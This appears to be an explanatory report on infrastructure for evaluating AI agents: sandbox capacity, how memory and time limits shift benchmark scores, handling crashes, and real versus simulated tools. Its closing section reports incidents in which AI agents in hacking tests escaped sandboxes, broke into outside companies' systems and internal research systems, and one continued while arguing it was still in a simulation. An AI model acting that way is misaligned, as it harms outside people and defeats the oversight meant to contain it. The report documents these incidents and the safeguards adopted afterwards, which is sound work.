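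A snapshot saves memory as well as files, so a copy can resume with its programs already running. If a task includes a database that takes a minute to start, the tester can start it once, take a snapshot and give every run a copy. *TideSand* (2026), a study of how to share machines among agents, mentions a related system, TrEnv-X, which reduces start-up and memory overhead with memory templates and reusable sandboxes. Copies of one snapshot can also begin with the same clock reading and random-number generator state, which the tester may have to reset.

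A tester can also keep a pool of sandboxes that are ready before any run asks for one. Agache and colleagues give a simple rule for its average size:

pool size = sandboxes needed per second × seconds to start one

Firecracker starts a microVM in 0.125 seconds, so one spare is enough for eight starts per second. If a sandbox instead took a minute to start, 32 concurrent runs of 20 seconds each would need 1.6 new sandboxes a second, and the pool would have to hold 96 spares, three times the number in use. For the 40-minute runs, one spare would be enough. A pool hides the wait, but preparing sandboxes early ties up resources, as *Sandman* (2026), which describes Amazon's sandbox service for training agents, also notes.

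Even when each sandbox boots quickly, delivering many at once can take minutes. Amazon's service took 308 seconds to deliver 10,000 sandboxes requested together, and a competing system, agent-sandbox, took 547 seconds. The service that passes commands to the sandbox also delays every call. For a command that did nothing, the median delay was 2 milliseconds with Amazon's service and 204 milliseconds with OpenSandbox, another competitor. Over 50 commands, those delays would add up to about 0.1 seconds and 10 seconds, respectively.

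### Local machines or rented ones?

According to Epoch AI, developers at All Hands originally needed several days to run the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Lite, a smaller version of SWE-bench. With 32 machines in parallel, they needed only several hours. Few testers have 32 spare machines, but they can rent sandboxes for the duration of a test.

Meridian Labs' *Inspect Sandboxes* connects Inspect to the sandbox providers Daytona and Modal. The sandboxes run on the provider's servers, so the tester needs neither Docker nor a Kubernetes cluster. Modal claims it can run up to a million sandboxes at once and create more than 10,000 per second. Even a small fraction of that capacity would be enough for any benchmark described here.

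Rented sandboxes don't suit every task. Meridian Labs' package supports tasks with several linked containers on Daytona but not on Modal, so it can't use Modal for a test in which the agent attacks a separate server. The tester also has to trust the provider's isolation and send the provider the task files, which may include private test questions. For dangerous tests, a machine the tester controls is easier to inspect and disconnect.

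For long tasks, the sandbox is a small part of the total cost. At an assumed price of one dollar per sandbox-hour, sandboxes for the 330 runs of Terminal-Bench would cost 220 dollars. Snorkel AI's total for Claude Opus 5.5 on that benchmark was about 4,700 dollars, probably for the same number of runs. Even if stronger isolation doubled the sandbox price, the whole test would cost less than 5% more. Saving money is therefore a weak reason to use an ordinary container when an expensive model works on long tasks. A better reason is the time needed to make every task compatible with stronger isolation.

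### How many sandboxes fit on one machine?

By default, Inspect runs at most twice as many Docker sandboxes at once as the machine has processors, so a machine with 16 processors gets 32. It also limits how many commands run at once, normally to one per processor. The number of runs in progress follows the number of connections to the model. UK AISI recommends allowing more runs than connections to keep both the model and the machine busy, since each run alternates between waiting for the model and running commands. To run more than 30 containers, the tester has to give Docker a larger range of network addresses. UK AISI warns that exceeding what the container software can handle leads to instability and failed evaluations.

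Memory often runs out before processor time. In the measurements published with *TideSand*, agents used the processor in short bursts but kept their memory occupied in between. Light tasks need little memory. The containers in *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs* used about 50 megabytes when idle and 200 at their peak, so 512 of them took up roughly 100 gigabytes, or 5% of a large server's memory. Firecracker's overhead of 3 megabytes per container would add 1.5 gigabytes to that, while QEMU's 131 megabytes would add 67 gigabytes, before counting the guests' operating systems.

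Operators fit more sandboxes on a machine by overcommitting, or allocating more memory and processor time in total than the machine has. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (2026) describes a platform on which one training job may request up to 32,000 sandboxes. On that platform, a single machine can host 3,200 containers but only 800 microVMs, so the stronger isolation of microVMs can require four times as many machines.

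Agache and colleagues call overcommitting a statistical bet. Amazon can make it safely because its customers run unrelated programs, which rarely all need the machine at once. The bet is riskier for runs of the same benchmark, which often start together, install similar packages and run their tests at about the same time, so their demands peak together. *TenonAgent* (2026) tested this with Firecracker on machines with 8 to 16 gigabytes of memory. When the system started every sandbox immediately, only 20% to 70% of attempts succeeded, mainly because memory ran out. Reclaiming memory from microVMs that were waiting for the model let more tools run at once without those failures.

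## How do limits on memory, processor and time change the score?

When Anthropic set up Terminal-Bench 2.0 on its own machines, its scores didn't match the official leaderboard. Up to 6% of tasks were failing because of container errors, most of them unrelated to the model's ability. The benchmark recommends an amount of memory and processor capacity for each task, which Anthropic and the leaderboard enforced differently. In February 2026, Anthropic published an experiment on how much this difference affects scores.

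### Guaranteed memory and the kill threshold

Container software has two memory settings. The guaranteed allocation is the amount the host machine reserves for a container, and the hard limit is the amount at which the host kills it. Anthropic had set both to the recommended value, which left no margin. Suppose that value is 4 gigabytes and the agent compiles a program that needs 3 gigabytes most of the time and 4.2 for one second. The host kills the container, which ends the run. With a hard limit of 12 gigabytes, the same run would continue. The leaderboard's sandbox provider tolerated such brief excesses.

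A processor limit slows a container instead of killing it. In *AOS-Bench* (2026), which tests how agents manage changing workloads, each container may use 400 milliseconds of processor time in every 100-millisecond period, the equivalent of four processors. A program that uses up its share has to wait for the next period.

Some programs can slow down drastically because they count all the host's processors instead of only those they are allowed to use. *Accelerate Bench* (2026) asks agents to speed up scientific software in containers with four to eight processor cores. One agent's program detected all 192 processors on the host and ran for 11 minutes, but with four threads it took 1.5 seconds. The same miscount can exhaust memory. Buchanan and colleagues mention a Terminal-Bench task in which the developer Z.ai had to limit the number of visible processors because builds ran too many steps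 in parallel and ran out of memory.

### Six settings for the same agent

Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench 2.0 with one Claude model and one harness at six resource settings, from strict enforcement to no limits at all. It gives figures for three of them:

| Setting | Infrastructure errors | Success rate compared with the strict setting |
|---|---|---|
| Strict: guarantee and hard limit both at the recommended value | 5.8% | – |
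| Up to three times the recommended value | 2.1% | About 2 points higher, within chance (p = 0.40) |
| No limits | 0.5% | 6 points higher (p < 0.01) |

Raising the limits to as much as about three times the recommended resources mainly reduced crashes. Anthropic reports that most of the runs that crashed at the strict setting would have failed anyway, because the agent hit the limit while pursuing an approach that wasn't leading to a solution. If so, the extra resources make the test more stable without making it easier, but the statistics alone don't establish this. If about half of the runs saved from crashing had succeeded, one would expect the score to rise by 2 points, and the experiment was too noisy to distinguish that from no rise.

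When limits were raised beyond three times the recommended value, infrastructure errors fell by another 1.6 points while the success rate rose by almost 4 points. Even if every run that avoided an infrastructure error as a result had succeeded, those runs would explain less than half of the rise. The rest must come from runs that would otherwise have failed without crashing. With more resources, an agent can install large packages, start memory-intensive processes and run heavy tests, so approaches that were impossible before can work.

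A task called `bn-fit-modify` shows how tight memory limits favor some language models over others. The agent has to fit a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how variables depend on one another. Some language models begin by installing Python's standard data-science packages, including pandas and scikit-learn. Under tight limits, the container runs out of memory during the installation, before the agent has written any of its solution. Others write the mathematics themselves with Python's built-in library, which needs far less memory. Both approaches can work when memory is plentiful, so the limit largely determines which models pass.

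Some of the 6 points probably came from faulty task settings. One of the tasks that improved most with more memory, `compile-compcert`, was among the eight that Buchanan and colleagues later found to have inadequate resources or a badly configured environment. Anthropic saw the same trend with its other models, though the size of the effect varied. It has not rigorously tested models from other companies.

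The effect was smaller on SWE-bench. Anthropic ran 227 problems ten times each at several memory settings. Scores rose steadily with memory but were only 1.54 points higher at five times the baseline, which makes sense because repairing a software project usually takes less memory than Terminal-Bench tasks. Given the noise that Bjarnason and colleagues measured on SWE-bench Verified, chance would produce a difference this large about one time in eight, but the steady rise makes chance a less likely explanation.

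### Tight limits or generous ones?

Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories*, ran 13 commercial models on Terminal-Bench 2.0 with the benchmark's memory and time limits, then without them. These are five of the results, each an average of five runs per task:

| Model | With limits | Without limits | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 62.7% | 74.6% | 11.9 |
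| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.9% | 83.1% | 9.2 |
| GPT-5.2-codex | 68.8% | 73.7% | 4.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.1% | 76.0% | 3.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 41.8% | 42.5% | 0.7 |

Gupta and colleagues put the typical gain from removing the limits at 5 to 10 points, but gains ranged from less than 1 point to almost 12. GPT-5.2 was 6 points behind GPT-5.2-codex with the limits and 1 point ahead without them. Each score has a margin of error of about 4 points, so that reversal could be due to chance. The weakest models gained least, presumably because more time and memory don't help with a task the model can't do.

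Tight limits favor agents that work economically, while generous limits favor agents that make full use of the resources available. Anthropic considers both legitimate to test. A company that plans to run each of its agents in 2 gigabytes of memory should test them in 2 gigabytes, because an agent that needs more will also fail in use. Generous limits seem better for a public comparison of what models can do, because tight limits make the score depend too much on things unrelated to the model, such as a slow network. However, under generous limits a wasteful agent looks as good as an efficient one unless the tester also reports time and memory use.

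Anthropic recommends that benchmarks specify both a guaranteed allocation and a higher hard limit for each task. The gap between them should be wide enough to prevent accidental kills but narrow enough that scores at the two levels differ only by chance. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a hard limit of three times the guarantee met that condition. Another benchmark might need a different multiple, so its developers would have to repeat the experiment.

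Buchanan and colleagues used a simpler rule in their repairs for version 2.1. Where a limit was too low, they raised it to at least 1.5 times what the reference solution and the tests needed. This ensures that a known correct solution can finish, but an agent also has to explore and may need much more. For two tasks, `gpt2-codegolf` and `torch-pipeline-parallelism`, the only repair was more memory, and the average pass rate across agents rose by just 3 and 2 points. Gupta and colleagues list both among a few tasks that models repeatedly time out on under the limits but solve reliably without them, so time was probably the tighter limit for these two.

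### Running out of time

In Buchanan and colleagues' tests on Terminal-Bench 2.1, more than half of the failed runs timed out. The share was 68% in Claude Code and 18% in Gemini CLI, though the two harnesses ran different models. When the researchers allowed up to 32 times as long, few runs timed out except those of small Qwen models. The agents still failed some tasks, so lack of time was not the only cause.

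An agent can lose time for reasons unrelated to its choices. Gupta and colleagues point to slow or overloaded model providers, whose delays and retries count against the time limit. They also found that running several tasks on one machine divides its network bandwidth, which slows the downloads that nearly every task requires. Two testers with the same agent and time limit can therefore get different scores if one of them runs ten containers at once. Anthropic has noticed pass rates changing with the time of day, probably because its models respond more slowly when traffic is heavy, but it hasn't measured the effect. It suggests repeating a test at different times and on different days.

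A longer time limit makes a test easier. In September 2025, OpenBlock Labs submitted a result that would have topped the Terminal-Bench leaderboard. Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard Integrity and Timeouts* (2025) explains that the company had given every task 30 minutes, when most tasks allowed 5. This raised the limit on 75 of the 80 tasks and lowered it on 3. The maintainers removed the score, although they believed the company had acted in good faith. OpenBlock Labs resubmitted with the correct limits and took first place again, so it had not needed the extra time to rank first. A later *leaderboard integrity update* from Terminal-Bench still lists the original submission as an instance of cheating.

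Similar mismatches occur in research papers, where no leaderboard enforces the rules. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026), a paper on a harness for long tasks, allowed 5 hours for every run on Terminal-Bench 2.1. The benchmark's own limits range from 6 to 200 minutes, according to *No More, No Less* (2026), a study of terminal agents. *LongHorizon-Harness* compares its harness fairly with Claude Code, which also had 5 hours, but it also compares its results with the official leaderboard, where the agents had much less time.

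Terminal-Bench 4.0 largely removed time as an obstacle. Marten explains that the maintainers followed the method of Anthropic's experiment. They ran the tasks with far more time, memory and processor capacity than they expected agents to need, then looked for reasonable limits that didn't affect the scores. Every task now has the same 8-hour time limit, which leading models rarely or never reach, although Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes did. It used 21.6 billion tokens on its leaderboard run, compared with 6.5 billion for Opus 5, and its running times varied widely.

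With a long time limit, stuck runs can use many sandbox-hours. In the previous section's example, 330 runs of 40 minutes took 220 sandbox-hours. If 16 of those runs hung until the 8-hour limit, they would take 128 hours. An 8-hour limit also gives equal credit to an agent that finishes in twenty minutes and one that takes nearly eight hours, so the score measures whether an agent can do the work but not whether it works fast enough for anyone to want to wait. Buchanan and colleagues address this by plotting the share of tasks solved against the time allowed. Their curves show that GLM 5.1 solves many of its tasks in much less time than the other agents they compared.

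The agent should know the limit, whatever it is. Since version 3.0, Terminal-Bench has told agents their time limit, and AOS-Bench states the number of processors and the amount of memory in the prompt. An agent with that information can choose an approach that uses fewer resources or save its work before time runs out.

An agent that runs out of time may still have done enough to pass. Buchanan and colleagues graded the work as it stood when time ran out, and 11.8% of the timed-out runs passed. At that rate, if 30 of 100 runs timed out, marking them all as failures would remove about 3 or 4 successes from the agent's score.

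### Six crashes in a hundred runs

Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks once each. It completes 60 and fails 34, and in the other 6 the container crashes. The tester can count the crashes as failures, exclude them or run those tasks again:

| Treatment of the six crashes | Calculation | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 60 / 100 | 60% |
| Exclude them | 60 / 94 | 63.8% |
| Rerun them, and 4 of the 6 succeed | 64 / 100 | 64% |
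| Rerun them, and none succeed | 60 / 100 | 60% |

Counting crashes as failures is unfair to the agent when the equipment was at fault, as with the Inspect errors described earlier, but it prevents testers from discarding inconvenient runs. For this reason, Gupta and colleagues count every failure, whether the agent or the equipment caused it.

Excluding crashed runs from the score is misleading when crashes are concentrated in certain tasks. Tasks that need a lot of memory crash more often, and if they are also harder than average, leaving them out makes the test easier. It can also mean that two agents are graded on different tasks. *TerminalWorld* (2026), a benchmark of real terminal work, had error rates of 2.5% to 5.5% depending on the model. Some errors occurred because the testing software could not install certain agents in older or unusual containers. Terminus-2 needs no installation,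 so it attempted those tasks, while excluding the errors would have dropped the tasks from those agents' scores.

The number of excluded runs can be large. Buchanan and colleagues removed about 27% of all runs because of infrastructure errors before analyzing why agents fail. That was reasonable for their purpose, since a run that never started provides no evidence about the agent. But if a published success rate left out that many runs, the score the agent would have received without crashes could lie anywhere in a 27-point range.

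When an agent causes its own crashes, the extra attempts that AISI warns about can greatly raise its score. If an agent crashes on half its attempts at a task because it chooses an approach that uses too much memory, and succeeds on the rest with one that uses less, its true success rate is 50%. If the tester repeats every crashed run until one finishes, the agent scores 100%. *SkillsBench* (2026), which tests whether written guidance helps agents, carries a similar risk because it counts a timeout as a failure only when no properly completed run is available to replace it. An agent that is sometimes too slow may therefore get another chance.

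*Accelerate Bench* avoids most of these problems by treating crashes according to their cause. If a cloud machine disappears or an image fails to build, the researchers substitute a run chosen in advance and count its result, whatever it is. If the agent's program runs out of memory or time, they grade the run like any other. They also release every run, including those they replaced.

Deciding the cause still takes judgment. *Accelerate Bench* attributes the failure to the agent when a container runs out of memory, whereas Anthropic classified such kills as infrastructure errors. Either classification can be right, depending on the limit. If the hard limit leaves no margin above the recommended value, a kill caused by a momentary spike is the tester's fault. If the limit is generous and the agent knows it, exceeding it is the agent's mistake and would also cause trouble outside a test.

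### What to publish with a score

Publishing the number of crashes lets readers check how much their treatment matters. In the example, they could work out that without crashes the agent would have scored between 60% and 66%. A tester should also publish:

- the guaranteed memory, the hard limit and the number of processors for each task, and whether the sandbox enforced them (AOS-Bench recorded a limit of 8 gigabytes, but containers could exceed it);
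- the time limit, whether waiting for the model counts toward it, and what the agent knew about its limits;
- how many runs shared a machine, and when the test took place;
- the number of timeouts and crashes by cause, and how each kind affected the score.

Anthropic advises skepticism toward leaderboard differences of less than 3 points when these details are missing. This rule of thumb is based mainly on Terminal-Bench 2.0, where changing the resources within a moderate range moved the score by almost 2 points, on top of the ordinary statistical error.

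*Terminal-Bench 2.0*, a web page that summarizes Claude Mythos Preview's results on that benchmark, gives a score of 82% over 445 runs. These runs used the standard time limits, with the recommended resources guaranteed and a hard limit at three times that level. When Anthropic also tested the model with a 4-hour limit and an early version of the 2.1 repairs, the score rose to 92.1%. Since both the time limit and the tasks had changed, the 10-point gain can't be credited to either one alone.

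## Should the tools in a test be real or simulated?

A tester can set memory and time limits and publish them with the score. Tools are harder to keep constant because many belong to companies that change them without notice. The tester can instead build a simulated version, which stays the same but may not behave like the original.

### Four versions of the refund tool

The shop's developers could build `issue_refund` for a test in four ways. They could connect it to the real payment system, which would produce real delays and error messages but would also refund a real 40 dollars. They could install the shop's own software on a test machine and fill it with copied or made-up orders. They could write a small program that looks up the order and records a refund. This program would follow only the rules its author knew about and chose to include. AutomationBench's 47 applications are simulations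 of this kind. Or they could pass each call to a second language model and ask it to make up the shop's reply.

Having the second model invent the replies takes the least work, since it needs little more than the tool's description. But unless a program also stores the orders, nothing keeps the replies consistent. The second model could confirm the refund and then, two calls later, return the same order with no refund. A grader would also have no database to compare with a target state.

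| | Realism | Repeatability | Safety | Cost and upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live service | Complete, including faults and usage limits | Poor, because data and pages change | Acceptable for lookups, poor for actions | Little to build, but frequent repairs |
| Real software on the tester's machines | High for the software, lower for the data | Good, with fixed versions and a reset before each run | Good | A lot of setup, then little upkeep |
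| Coded simulation | Limited to what its authors included | Very good | Very good | A lot to write, cheap to run |
| Replies invented by a language model | Plausible, but possibly wrong or contradictory | Poor, unless the tester saves the replies | Very good | Little to build, but every reply costs money |

### Services that change between tests

ToolBench, a 2023 benchmark, let models call thousands of live public web interfaces, some of which later changed or vanished. A new model could then fail a task that an older one had passed if the tools had changed in the meantime. StableToolBench addressed this in 2024 with a virtual server that returned saved replies and used a language model to generate missing ones. Kamiński and colleagues point out that saved replies preserve individual calls but not whole sequences of them, so an agent that tries a new sequence soon needs replies that were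 never saved.

The first version of OSWorld had the same trouble with websites after its release in April 2024. XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) describes sites that blocked agents or showed them CAPTCHAs, the puzzles meant to keep programs out. Speedtest.net dropped an export feature that one task required, and booking tasks expired as their dates passed. About ten people spent roughly two months fixing more than 300 reported problems, even though the team had spent over 400 hours checking the tasks before release. Live websites caused only some of these problems, and many instructions were also ambiguous.

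A small website redesign can break a task. In an example from Epoch AI, the agent has to find the cheapest hotel in New York on TripAdvisor, and the grader looks for certain elements at exact positions in the page's code. If TripAdvisor rearranges the page, no agent can pass. Epoch AI estimates that about 10% of OSWorld's tasks rely on live data. For *cua-speedrun*, a project to measure agents' speed, Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues (2026) kept only 295 of the original 369 tasks, dropping the other 20% because they needed a live public service. The higher figure presumably includes tasks that need a site to be reachable but don't depend on what it currently shows.

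As with Terminal-Bench, the repairs made old and new scores hard to compare. The OSWorld team changed most of the instructions in July 2025, and later changed about another 10%.

Kamiński and colleagues measured how much live services change by repeating recorded calls on MCP servers. Of the 938 calls that completed, on 113 servers, only 33% returned exactly the same result. The share was 90% for developer tools, 58% for finance, 25% for government statistics and 19% for science and health. Nearly all the other calls still worked but returned something different, and only 0.4% failed because of a changed format or missing data. Another 320 calls failed for unknown reasons, but even if all of those were lasting faults, at most 26% of calls would be broken. A tester who watches only for errors would therefore miss most of the change. Some differences don't affect the task, though, since a search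 may return its results in a new order and still contain the right answer.

Bandi and colleagues accept some of this drift in MCP-Atlas because they want real replies, usage limits and errors. They fix the version of each MCP server, restart its container for every run, and ask only questions whose answers should not change over time. But many MCP servers connect the agent to an outside service. A weather server fixed at its January version still returns today's weather, and it may stop working if the weather company renames a field.

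MCP-Atlas has no tasks that change anything, because sent messages and edited records would carry over from one run to the next. In DynamicMCPBench, from Kamiński and colleagues, about 88% of tasks read live data and 12% change something. Any server that can make changes has to run in a sandbox. The sandboxed tasks are more fragile, since some fail only because the file or table they mention doesn't exist when the test runs.

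### Real software on the tester's own machines

*SaaS-Bench* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 23 open-source business applications that run in containers and have real logins, databases and business rules. The application versions stay fixed, and the testing software restores the same data before every task. This setup comes close to the realism of a live service, whose software and data can change between test runs.

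Newly installed software is empty, though. Shi and colleagues studied the structure of each application's database and filled it with suitable public data where they could find it, and with records from a language model where they couldn't. Experts then reviewed the result. Clutter is probably the hardest thing to reproduce this way. A customer database that a sales team has used for ten years contains duplicates, abandoned entries and notes in the wrong field, and a model asked for realistic records may well leave these flaws out.

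This approach also works only for software that the tester can install. The Tool Decathlon (Toolathlon) uses real Notion and email tools, but *MCP-Persona* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) notes that it leaves out social media and workplace chat, where tools depend on personal accounts and permissions.

*OSWorld 2.0* (Yuan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) runs its own versions of 31 websites. A few, such as GitLab, are real software that anyone can install. Most are imitations, such as MailHub for Gmail and TeamChat for Slack. The names differ so that an agent that closes a tab by mistake doesn't end up on the real Gmail. Before each task, the testing software loads a file with the site's emails, accounts or orders, and afterwards the grader reads the final data. Controlling the sites also allows tests that would be awkward on a live service, such as some tasks in which a new email arrives while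 the agent is working and changes what it has to do.

Simulated tools have quirks of their own that an agent could exploit. The template for OSWorld 2.0's sites includes a page where task authors can view and edit the stored data. An agent that reached this page could write in the correct end state without doing the task. Yuan and colleagues searched for shortcuts through files, interfaces and browser storage before the release, but warn that agents may still learn to exploit such quirks over time.

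### How closely can code imitate a real application?

Wang and colleagues simulated 12 MCP servers for personal applications, including Slack, Instagram and the workplace suite Lark, and tested how closely the Lark simulation matched the real tools.

The researchers first studied the real tools through test accounts. People wrote valid calls for each tool, and a language model turned these into faulty ones with a wrong data type, a missing field, a number out of range or contradictory arguments. The researchers sent all the calls to the real servers and saved the replies. A language model then used the replies to write a Python program for each tool. The program for adding calendar events, for example, checks that the calendar exists before it adds an event, then saves the change. The language model finishes its work on each tool before the test begins, so the same call on the same data should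 get the same reply every time.

To check the result, Wang and colleagues took 50 recorded interactions with Lark's 14 tools, half successful and half failed. They first gave the simulation the data the real system had held at the time of each interaction. Otherwise a call could have failed just because the simulation had no record of the user. For comparison, they had another simulation written from the tools' documentation alone.

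| Simulation | Successful calls that also succeeded | Failed calls that also failed | Overall agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Based on real replies | 23 of 25 | 24 of 25 | 94% |
| Based on documentation only | 12 of 25 | 17 of 25 | 58% |

Guessing would have given about 50%, so the documentation alone was of little use. The simulation based on it often enforced rules that Lark doesn't have and rejected more than half of the valid calls.

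The simulation based on real replies also matched Lark's wording much more closely, scoring 0.87 on METEOR, a measure of text similarity, while the other scored 0.32. The wording matters because agents rely on error messages to correct themselves. To schedule a meeting in Lark, an agent needs the host's internal ID, but the user may have given only a phone number. If the real tool's error message identifies the faulty field and the simulation returns "request failed", the simulated task is harder than the real one.

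The 94% is good evidence for the method but weaker evidence for the benchmark as a whole. It comes from only 50 interactions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 84% to 98%, and Lark is only one of the 12 servers. Small differences also add up over a task. If the simulation departed from Lark on 6% of calls, independently of one another, a task with six calls would match the original throughout only about 69% of the time. Because the researchers supplied the real data, they tested the tools' rules but not whether the made-up accounts resemble real ones.

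### What an agent loses without the internet

A simulated tool doesn't need an internet connection, but the agent may use one for other reasons. Epoch AI observed Claude Sonnet 4 downloading two Python packages, openpyxl and pandas, while it collected contact details from documents into an Excel table. Without a connection, the installation would have failed, and the same instruction would have been harder to carry out because the model could have used only what was already on the machine.

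An agent without an internet connection also loses search and current documentation. If a programming library changed after the model's training, the agent can't read the new manual, so it may write code for the old version and have to work out the changes from error messages. A tester can install manuals and common packages in advance, but this helps most when the agent uses the packages the tester chose.

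The tester can restore part of what is lost in several ways. One is to allow connections to approved addresses only, as Bandi and colleagues do for the servers in MCP-Atlas. This keeps the real services, but they can still change over time. For packages, a local mirror is usually better. This is a copy of a package collection, frozen on a certain date and kept on the tester's own network. Agents can install any package from it, and every run gets the same versions. If the task is to repair a program, the tester can choose a date before the repair was released. However, a mirror takes a lot of storage and doesn't replace a search engine.

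Recorded replies work for searches and other lookups, as long as the agent makes roughly the same request as an earlier one. DynamicMCPBench returns a recording if the new call is similar enough to the old one, with a threshold of 0.75, where 1 means identical. Lowering the threshold allows for harmless differences in wording but can also hide mistakes. Python's difflib, the benchmark's fallback for this comparison, rates the order numbers 5127 and 5172 as exactly 0.75 similar. An agent that mixed them up might therefore receive the right order anyway, which would not happen with a real shop. The grader could still catch the wrong number if the task specifies the right one.

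The simplest solution is to leave out the tasks that need the internet. OpenAI did this when it reported scores on the offline set of OSWorld 2.0. The benchmark's email and banking sites don't depend on the internet, so the offline set mainly excludes the open web, which agents can search and browse in the full version. The results are easier to repeat, but they don't cover work that involves looking something up online.

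Readers also need to check which tasks a score covers. GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on the offline set, while Aggarwal and colleagues measured up to 76.9% on a different selection of 52 tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 54.8% on all 108 tasks in June. All three figures include partial credit, but the gap between Astra and Opus 4.8 reflects different tasks as well as different models. Anthropic has also published results with modified tasks and grading, and OpenAI left them out of its comparison because of those changes.

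### Realism or a stable score?

The best argument for real tools is that a simulation contains only the difficulties its designers knew about. Real services load slowly, limit how often an agent can call them, and wrongly flag agents as attackers. Shi and colleagues cite Online-Mind2Web, a 2025 study, as evidence that much of the reported progress in web agents disappears outside controlled offline settings.

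Even a difference that looks like an improvement can cause problems. Aggarwal and colleagues built a connection between agents and a test desktop that cut the delay between an action and the next screenshot from two or three seconds to less than 0.03 seconds. As a result, some agents took longer to finish their tasks. In one run, GPT-6 Astra opened a "Save As" window, received a screenshot taken before the window appeared, and requested another 5.8 seconds later. The models had been trained only with the old delay, which gave the application time to respond. A simulated tool that answers instantly could mislead testers in a similar way.

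The case for simulation is that scores from a changing service aren't comparable. *UI-Venus-2 Technical Report* (2026), which compares models on live websites, warns that the sites may vary with the test date. If a travel site blocks robots while one agent is tested but not while another is, the block can create a gap between their scores that has nothing to do with skill. The usual margins of error don't account for such changes, and repeating the runs a month later doesn't solve the problem, because the sites may have changed again.

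The argument that simulated tools make agents easier to compare seems stronger if the simulations can include faults, as Princeton's reliability tests did. Simulated faults, unlike real ones, can occur at the same rate for every agent. Wang and colleagues' method also records error messages from the real tool, so programmers don't have to invent the faults, but it can't capture faults that didn't occur during recording.

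A simulation is good enough for choosing between agents if it ranks them in the same order as the real tools do, even if the scores differ. Running the same agents on the same tasks with both kinds of tool, in the same week and with the same starting data, tests this directly. A simulation that gets most individual calls right may still change the ranking, because the calls it gets wrong may be ones that only some agents make. In the earlier results, the Terminal-Bench repairs hardly changed the ranking, but they mostly affected tests and settings. The edits to the tools themselves in MCPEvol-Bench lowered some models' scores far more than others', which could easily reverse a close ranking.

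Most testers would do best to compare agents on simulated tools or private copies, and to run a small set of harmless lookups on the live services as a check. If the agents rank differently on the live services, the simulation is probably missing something important. The shop has an easier choice than most because it owns the software behind `issue_refund`. It can install a second copy, load last month's orders with the customers' names changed, and let the agent issue refunds freely.

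## What have failures of test sandboxes shown?

A private copy of the shop protects real customers only if the agent can't reach anything real from it. In July and August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI each disclosed that agents had acted against outside people or organizations during tests. All of these tests measured hacking skills. The testers had switched off the safeguards that normally keep released models from attacking computers, to find out what the models could do without them.

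### OpenAI's test and Hugging Face

ExploitGym is a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must exploit a software vulnerability to retrieve a secret text, called a flag. OpenAI uses it to measure how well its models can hack and to decide what safeguards they need. The company assumed that its sandboxes were sealed. According to OpenAI's technical report, the sandboxes had no direct internet connection and could install software only through a package service on the company's network.

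In July, agents found previously unknown flaws in that service and used them to reach the internet. They were looking for answers to their tasks and guessed that Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, might have them. By July 13, they had run code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. According to an update from OpenAI (2026), they also got into four accounts on four other services. They later gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own research systems. An internal model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of this, though GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

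OpenAI had an earlier chance to intervene on June 27, when a monitoring tool raised an alert. The staff on duty traced the activity to an ExploitGym run but advised that there was no need to stop it. After an outage in early July, OpenAI repaired the package service and resumed testing on July 7. The agents were on the internet the next day. OpenAI connected the agents to the intrusion on July 20, four days after Hugging Face made it public.

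OpenAI has since blocked ExploitGym and removed the package service from these sandboxes. It now runs high-risk code in virtual machines behind two independent layers of network controls. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) also describes a new rule that staff must pause the activity after a severe alert unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

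### Four cases at Anthropic

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three incidents among 141,006 runs. Anthropic later found a fourth in transcripts the first search had missed. It then extended the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe.

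All four incidents occurred in exercises built by Irregular, an outside partner. In each exercise, the agent had to retrieve a flag from a fictional target, and the prompt described the exercise as a simulation without internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, the agents did have internet access, so they didn't have to break out of a sandbox to get online.

| Model | Outside systems affected | What the agent did when the systems appeared to be real |
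|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | One company, from which it downloaded user data and deleted records | Recognized that the company was real and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 15 systems that ran harmful software it had published, and a security company's database | Argued that it was still in a simulation and continued |
| Internal research model | One company's web application | Stopped once it concluded that the target was real |
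| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Third parties | Broke in after it was unable to abort its task |

Anthropic initially managed to reach two of the first three organizations, and neither had noticed the activity.

Anthropic paused its cybersecurity tests of unreleased models. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a new classifier that checks for attempts to leave the test. When it detects one, it blocks the tool call before it runs, ends the run and alerts a person. Outside testers who use unreleased models with reduced safeguards must now keep the internet off by default, verify this before each test, confirm that every task can be solved, and monitor runs live.

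Evaluators must state limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as facts, such as "You do not have internet access". If someone leaves the connection open by mistake, the instruction still applies, but the factual statement becomes false and may lead the agent to treat real systems as part of the exercise.

### AISI's 122 runs

AISI was comparing a new cyber range, a simulated network for hacking exercises, with an existing one. It deliberately gave the agents internet access so they could download tools, and assumed they would attack only the simulated networks. OpenAI, whose model was among those tested, says the prompt named the permitted networks and several prohibited systems. But AISI's *Incident Report* acknowledges that the agents had no specific instructions against using the internet in other ways or manipulating people.

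| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 122 | 10 | 19 |

Mythos 5 went beyond the test in 21% of its runs, but that figure is a poor estimate of how often it would do so elsewhere. A single agent took most of these actions in one sustained effort, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind.

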